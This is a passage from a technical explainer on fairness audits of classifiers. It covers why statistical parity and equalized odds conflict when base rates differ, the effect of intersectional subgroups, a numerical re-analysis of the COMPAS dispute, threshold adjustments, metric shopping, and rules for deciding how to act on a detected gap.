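Small selections also pass easily. In a diabetes data set where 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive label, the solver succeeded only when it selected between 5% and 10% of patients. If it selects 5% of patients and 70% of those selected have diabetes, it finds about 6% of the people with diabetes. At rates this low, true positive rates of 3% and 8% would count as equal.

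Finally, Bell and colleagues did not include statistical parity, and their optimism doesn't carry over to it. They calculate that when accuracy and both error rates must match within a tolerance, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

$$\frac{4\delta}{|p_A-p_B|} - \frac{4\delta^2}{|p_A-p_B|^2}.$$

With a 5-point tolerance and a 20-point base-rate gap, 75% of systems meet the accuracy condition, and 75% meet the same condition applied to selection rates. But the accuracy condition excludes systems whose false positive and false negative rates are far apart, so a perfect system qualifies. The selection condition excludes systems that are far from guessing, including every system with $T - F$ above 0.5. The number of qualifying systems is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know whether the good ones are among them.

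If allowing a tolerance does not resolve the conflict, a provider might try to change the base rates. The easy way is to resample the data until the rates match, but this can mislead. Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from an audit study.

Base rates can also change because people respond to the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply, for example by repaying a loan, based on how burdensome compliance is and how much the classifier's decision matters to them. A designer can then choose rewards that bring both groups to the same base rate, which makes equal error rates and predictive parity compatible. If compliance is generally more burdensome for one group,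 the designer has to offer that group a larger reward, so equalizing the error rates makes the rewards unequal. The model does not help an auditor with a fixed audit set, because the behavior has already happened, but it implies that the conflict could be larger or smaller at the next audit.

### Why many subgroups make it worse

A group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' base rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate at or above that average and at least one has a rate at or below it. Bell and colleagues use this to prove that the largest base-rate gap between intersectional groups, such as those defined by both race and sex, is never smaller than the gap between the original groups.

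Suppose half of each group in the loan example is under 40, and the system keeps its true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in every subgroup.

| | Base rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, under 40 | 40% | 44% |
| Group A, 40 and over | 60% | 56% |
| Group B, under 40 | 10% | 26% |
| Group B, 40 and over | 50% | 50% |

The largest selection gap has grown from 12 points to 30, although the system still meets equalized odds everywhere. To keep all three gaps between the two extreme subgroups within 5 points, $T - F$ could be at most 0.2.

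A search over subgroups usually compares each one with the overall rates, and the split works for that target too. If $p$, $T$ and $F$ are the overall rates, a subgroup with base rate $p_G$ can be within δ on all three measures only if

$$|p_G - p| \le \frac{2\delta}{T - F}.$$

For the loan system and a 5-point tolerance, the limit is 16.7 points from the overall base rate of 40%. As long as the overall rates stay the same, every subgroup with a base rate below 23% or above 57% must fail at least one of the two metrics, whatever the lender does for it. These subgroups are the under-40s in group B and the over-40s in group A. An auditor with labels can identify them before running any fairness tests. Group B as a whole is only 10 points from the overall base rate, so it could pass on every measure.

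Small subgroups can make the metrics appear to conflict even when the true base rates are equal. The identity holds for the counts in the audit set as well as for the true rates, and the observed base rate in a small subgroup can be far from the true one. If 100 subgroups of 30 people all had a true base rate of 40%, the lowest and highest observed rates would typically be about 18% and 62%. The observed selection and error rates could not then all be equal across subgroups, even if the system treated every subgroup identically.

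Real conflicts can also go undetected in groups this small. If the audit set included only 30 of group B's under-40s, the standard error of their 18-point gap from the overall selection rate would be about 8 points. The $z$ would be about 2.2, below the 3.29 required by a Bonferroni correction for 100 subgroups.

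## What to do when the two audits disagree

When base rates differ between groups, the same decisions can pass one audit and fail the other. An auditor who gets conflicting results has to find the cause, then decide what to do about a gap that only one metric detects.

### How often the results conflict

Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured both gaps between men and women for eight neural networks that predict high incomes. Four are the ordinary models from their experiments on how many queries an audit needs. They trained the other four with a limit on the gap in selection rates. The table applies their 5-point tolerance to the gaps in the full test data.

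| Data and model | Selection gap | True positive gap | Selection rates | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, robust | 9.2 points | 2.0 points | Fail | Pass |
| Survey, unstable | 8.9 | 0.9 | Fail | Pass |
| Survey, robust, parity-trained | 2.9 | 6.1 | Pass | Fail |
| Survey, unstable, parity-trained | 8.2 | 0.1 | Fail | Pass |
| Adult, robust | 17.2 | 7.5 | Fail | Fail |
| Adult, unstable | 17.1 | 8.2 | Fail | Fail |
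| Adult, robust, parity-trained | 0.4 | 32.3 | Pass | Fail |
| Adult, unstable, parity-trained | 14.2 | 2.1 | Fail | Pass |

Six of the eight models pass one audit and fail the other, and the remaining two fail both. Two of the parity-trained models still fail on selection rates. Their training allowed a 5-point gap and stopped after at most two rounds of adjustment, while the robust models had a 2-point limit and up to ten rounds. An auditor should therefore not treat a provider's statement that it trained a model for parity as evidence that the model achieves it.

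The robust Adult model is the most extreme case. Parity training cut its selection gap from 17.2 points to 0.4 but raised its true positive rate gap from 7.5 to 32.3. After parity training, women probably had the higher true positive rate. Men's base rate in these data is about 20 points higher, so a model that selects both sexes equally often must have a higher true or false positive rate for women. A signed gap would have shown whether this is right, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues report only the size of each gap.

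Equal selection rates also reduce accuracy here. Bargh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when base rates differ, any classifier with statistical parity must make many mistakes in at least one group. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate, so under statistical parity the error rates for men and women in the Adult data must add up to at least about 20%.

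The number of conflicts depends on the tolerance. At 10 points, all four survey models pass both audits, while all four Adult models still pass one and fail the other. Narla published statistical parity and equalized odds figures for 21 models in fields from criminal justice to farm lending. Before any adjustment, 7 of them pass both audits at 10 points and 14 fail both. At 5 points, three of the 21 pass one and fail the other.

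*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also finds that different metrics can give conflicting assessments of the same face recognition model. It calls fairness evaluation "inherently unstable" and criticizes reporting a single metric. The criticism is fair, but "unstable" suggests that the disagreement comes from noise. Two metrics can disagree even with unlimited data, because they compare different people.

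### The COMPAS dispute in numbers

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes the counts needed to calculate every metric for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. "Selected" means a medium or high risk score, and a positive label means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
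| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 (9.6 to 14.6) |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 (21.6 to 26.5) |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 (16.0 to 23.5) |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 (18.2 to 24.5) |
| Share of the selected who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 (−0.03 to 7.7) |

ProPublica based its accusation on the false positive rates, which differ by more than any plausible tolerance. The finding does not depend on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only high scores as selected, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given one.

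In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, says that Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe based its case on predictive parity, but the evidence for parity is weaker than the small gap suggests. White defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk reoffended slightly less often than black defendants with the same rating, so the gap runs against white defendants. The 90% interval for the gap is 0.6 to 7.1 points, so an auditor could neither flag the gap as larger than a 5-point tolerance nor certify that it was within it.

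Little of the 24.0-point selection gap comes directly from base rates. If the base-rate term uses white defendants' error rates, differences in base rates account for 3.5 points, true positive rates for 10.2 and false positive rates for 10.4. If it uses black defendants' error rates, the figures are 3.3, 7.8 and 13.0. Either way, more than 20 points come from COMPAS rating black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants with the same later record.

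This does not prove that COMPAS held black defendants to a stricter standard. ProPublica found that white defendants' scores clustered at the low end while black defendants' scores were spread evenly. A single cut-off then selects a larger share of black defendants than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who do not, which is the infra-marginality problem again.

### COMPAS beyond black and white

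Cherian and Candès searched the COMPAS data by race, sex and age together. They first looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. Their audit flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Among black defendants, the flags fell on the younger ones. ProPublica's regression had similarly found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for race, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending.

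They then audited predictive parity, the metric that Northpointe preferred. For black and white defendants as a whole, their lower bound of 1.87 points favors Northpointe's narrower claim, that a high-risk rating does not overstate black defendants' risk compared with white defendants'. But the audit flagged three other groups in which a high-risk rating was correct at least 5 points less often than average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. ProPublica had also found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A company that chose predictive parity to answer a complaint about race would therefore still have had to explain a finding about sex.

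Tang and colleagues examined the same question and got a lower bound of 2.51 points at 90% confidence for the difference between black and white defendants. They point out that the verdict depends on the tolerance. The gap is a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points.

The bound is too high because, as in their earlier COMPAS analysis, they treat the white defendants' rate as known. ProPublica's counts give exactly 2.51 when the calculation includes only the uncertainty about the 2,174 black defendants. Adding the uncertainty about the 854 white defendants lowers the bound to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. An auditor with a 1-point tolerance would then flag the gap at 90% confidence but not at 95%.

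Tang and colleagues also report that a high-risk rating was correct at least 15.4 percentage points less often for white women under 25 than on average. That bound is not corrected for the number of subgroups, but it agrees with the result of Cherian and Candès's search, which is.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders. ProPublica kept people who had reoffended even if they were screened too recently to allow two years of follow-up, but dropped people screened just as recently who had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

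The error changes the predictive values but barely affects the true and false positive rates, because each rate is calculated among people with the same outcome. If the correction lowers the odds of reoffending by the same proportion in both groups, the shares of higher-risk ratings that are correct fall from 63% and 59% to about 54% and 50%. The gap between races stays at about 4 points, but nearly half of the people rated higher-risk would not have reoffended.

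### When an adjustment improves only one metric

Providers often respond to a failed audit by adjusting the system. Narla tested a common method that gives each group its own cut-off on the model's scores without changing the model. He applied it twice to each of the 21 models, once to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates.

The parity adjustment reduced the selection gap in 9 of the 14 models whose original gap was above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 models that started below 5 points. The two adjustments sometimes had very different effects on the same model. For a model predicting students' maths results, the error-rate adjustment reduced the error-rate gap from 31.4 to 11.4 points, while the parity adjustment reduced the selection gap only from 23.7 to 21.5. For a model of health-care use, the parity adjustment reduced the selection gap from 6.9 to 1.3,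 while the error-rate adjustment reduced the error-rate gap only from 3.4 to 3.0.

Narla reports each metric only after the adjustment designed for it, so these results do not show how a parity adjustment affects equalized odds. The Adult model that went from 7.5 to 32.3 points is better evidence of this effect.

Narla's checks found three ways in which a before-and-after comparison can mislead:

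- **Tiny groups.** The COMPAS test set contained one Native American and seven Asian defendants. One model had an equalized odds gap of 100 points, which fell to 29.6 without the groups under 30 people. For another, parity adjustment seemed to widen the selection gap from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but in the larger groups it narrowed the gap from 38.5 to 18.7.
- **Cut-offs fitted to the training data.** One of the student models got worse, from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records that the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7.
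- **Equal ratios at a worse level.** A loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, and only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted.

Some of the rise in predicted defaults came from a change in the method's objective, and Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness constraint. Even so, an auditor who saw only the ratio would have recorded a success.

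### A procedure for running both audits

The following order keeps the choice of metric separate from the results.

1. Before seeing any decisions, write down the primary metric, the groups, the target, the tolerance and the cases to exclude. Give a dated copy to someone outside the audit.
2. Run both audits on the same people.
3. Split the selection gap into its base-rate and error-rate parts.
4. Investigate where the base-rate gap comes from, including errors in the label.
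5. Correct the tests for the number of metrics.
6. Report both results with intervals, and publish the four counts for each group.

The primary metric determines the verdict. The other metric helps explain it, but the auditor should not use it to overturn the verdict.

Suppose the loan auditor names statistical parity as the primary metric, with the other group's rate as the target and a tolerance of 5 points. The table compares the original system with the parity system, which lowers group B's cut-off until the selection rates are equal. The three intervals for each system share a 5% chance of error, so each has 98.3% confidence. Gaps are group A's rate minus group B's.

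| Percentage points | Original system | Parity system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 12.0 (6.7 to 17.3) | 0 (−5.4 to 5.4) |
| True positive gap | 0 (−7.0 to 7.0) | −10.0 (−16.0 to −4.0) |
| False positive gap | 0 (−5.6 to 5.6) | −12.9 (−18.9 to −6.8) |
| Part of the selection gap from base rates | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Part from true positive rates | 0 | −5.0 |
| Part from false positive rates | 0 | −6.4 |

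Testing three gaps raises the cut-off for a flag from 1.645 to 2.13. The original system's selection gap gives a statistic of 3.2, so the auditor flags it. For the parity system, the auditor flags the false positive gap, at 3.1, but not the true positive gap, at 2.0. At the uncorrected cut-off, the auditor would have flagged both.

The correction affects certificates too. If the auditor is willing to certify either statistical parity or equalized odds, each claim can have a 2.5% chance of error and the cut-off is 1.96. The parity system gets a certificate for statistical parity because its statistic is 2.2. The original system's true positive rates give a statistic of only 1.7, so it does not get a certificate for equalized odds.

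In both systems, about 12 points come from the difference in base rates, so the auditor has to look at that difference next.

### Checking the base-rate gap

The split is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose 200 of group B's 700 recorded defaulters in fact repaid but the lender's records missed the payments, and the system approved 20% of them, the same rate as for the other recorded defaulters. Group B then has 500 people who repaid, the same as group A, and the system approved 280 of them.

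| Group B | With the recorded labels | With corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Part of the 12-point gap from base rates | 12 | 0 |
| Part from error rates | 0 | 12 |

The decisions are the same in both columns. Judged by the recorded labels, the system treats people with the same label alike. Judged by the corrected labels, it refuses creditworthy members of group B far more often than creditworthy members of group A. An auditor who finds that a selection gap comes entirely from base rates should therefore estimate how many labels would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, and judge whether that many errors are plausible.

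ProPublica's description of its method shows what to check. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets or missed court hearings as reoffending. It matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. An auditor should ask whether matching errors are more common in one group, whether everyone had the same follow-up period, and whether the police or the lender looked equally hard for bad outcomes in each group.

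If the labels are accurate, the difference may be real, but the auditor may still need to explain it. For example, a lender that charges group B higher interest may be causing some of the defaults that it then uses to justify refusals.

### Choosing the metric afterwards

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two ways to manipulate an audit. In *intra-metric* hacking, the analyst keeps one metric and varies the attributes until the result suits them. In one example, two people inspect a year of an algorithm's decisions, and each finds attributes on which the algorithm appears biased against them. Meding and Hagendorff treat this as a form of p-hacking, which means running many tests and reporting the significant ones. In *inter-metric* hacking, the analyst keeps the attributes and searches for a metric that gives the desired result. The paper shows that both methods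 work on real data.

The 2,000 loan decisions fail the four-fifths rule, but a lender could truthfully report that error rates are identical across the groups instead. The lender could also clear the 80% threshold by comparing group B's approval rate with the overall rate, or by comparing refusal rates instead of approval rates.

Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent this, because the correction protects the provider from false flags and makes a system harder to flag with each added metric. If the lender persuaded the auditor to test 100 metrics, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 3.29, and the auditor would flag neither the original system at 3.2 nor the parity system at 3.1. The plan therefore has to fix the number of metrics as well as their names.

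A critic can misuse the same search, because testing enough metrics on enough attributes will turn up a false alarm even in a fair system.

A reader who suspects a selective report can often recover the missing metric. If the report gives a group's base rate $p$, its selection rate $s$ and the share $V$ of selected people with a positive label, then

$$T = \frac{sV}{p}, \qquad F = \frac{s(1-V)}{1-p}.$$

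For black defendants in the COMPAS data, the base rate $p$ is 51.4%, the selection rate $s$ is 58.8% and the predictive value $V$ is 63.0%. The formulas give a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 45%. So a company that published only these three rates for each group would have let readers calculate ProPublica's finding. Any three independent figures of this kind are enough to calculate the others. Readers can't do this check if a report leaves out the base rates or the group sizes, which is a reason for suspicion.

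Other signs are a tolerance that changes from one metric to the next, a target with no stated justification, and groups that appear in the description of the data but not in the results. A dated plan makes these easier to spot, because the reader can compare it with the published audit.

### Deciding what to do about a gap

A flag shows that a gap exceeds the tolerance, but the provider still has to choose a response. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule with four possible recommendations: mitigate the gap, collect more data, monitor the system, or do nothing. The rule uses four pieces of evidence:

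- the observed gap
- the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of people in the subgroup with a positive label

Strong evidence of a gap in a large subgroup calls for mitigation. A gap that looks serious but comes from a small subgroup or has a wide uncertainty interval calls for more data, and weaker signs call for monitoring. The thresholds depend on the setting, because an unnecessary intervention or an overlooked gap does more harm in some uses than in others.

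In simulations, they compared their rule with simpler ones. A "false alarm" is an unnecessary intervention, and "missed bias" is a failure to intervene when intervention is needed.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Use the confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Use a practical threshold alone | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
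| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Their rule costs 19.2% less than acting on the observed gap. The saving is modest given how far both error rates fall, so much of the remaining cost probably comes from data collection and monitoring. The definitions also need care, because a rule that always mitigates has a missed-bias rate of 0.5% even though it never fails to intervene.

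Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of benchmark data. Acting on the gap alone would have meant mitigation in 32 of them. Of those 32, their rule recommended mitigation in 8, data collection in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows the right answer in these audits, so Fan and Wang judged the recommendations by how stable they remained when the data were resampled. They acknowledge that a stable recommendation can still be wrong, and they have not observed what happens after an organisation follows the advice.

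The rule works worst when real violations are rare. In that simulation, the version with calibrated thresholds had a 54.5% higher cost than the best possible rule for the setting, because it waited too long for evidence. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest pooling outside data, deliberately sampling small subgroups, or acting as a precaution. Collecting more data also doesn't help the people the system harms in the meantime, so a recommendation to collect it should include a deadline.

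Monitoring also needs a stopping rule. Narla tested one that adds up how far the selection gap exceeds 11 points at each check and raises an alert when the total passes 10. In a simulation, it flagged nine of the 21 adjusted models within two checks, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Five others met the limit at first, and the rule flagged them seven or eight checks into a simulated drift back towards their original gaps. The simulation set the size of that drift, so the test shows that the alarm works but not how often real systems drift.

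Fan and Wang's rule applies to one gap at a time, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two metrics. An auditor who used it on the original loan system might recommend reducing the selection gap, and the obvious way to do that would open a gap in error rates. The pattern of results is a better guide to what to investigate before anyone changes the system.

| Selection gap | Error-rate gaps | Possible causes | What to check first |
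|---|---|---|---|
| Above the tolerance | Within it | Different base rates, or labels that conceal unequal treatment | How the labels were recorded, and whether the provider can justify the selection criteria |
| Within the tolerance | Above it | An adjustment that offsets different base rates, or careless selection in one group | Which people gained or lost, and whether being selected helped them |
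| Above the tolerance | Above it | Poorer prediction for one group, or one cut-off applied to groups with different risks | Whether people with the same score have the same outcomes, and what information the system ignored |
| Inconclusive | Any | Too few people, or too few with one of the labels | How many more people the audit needs, and how long that would take |
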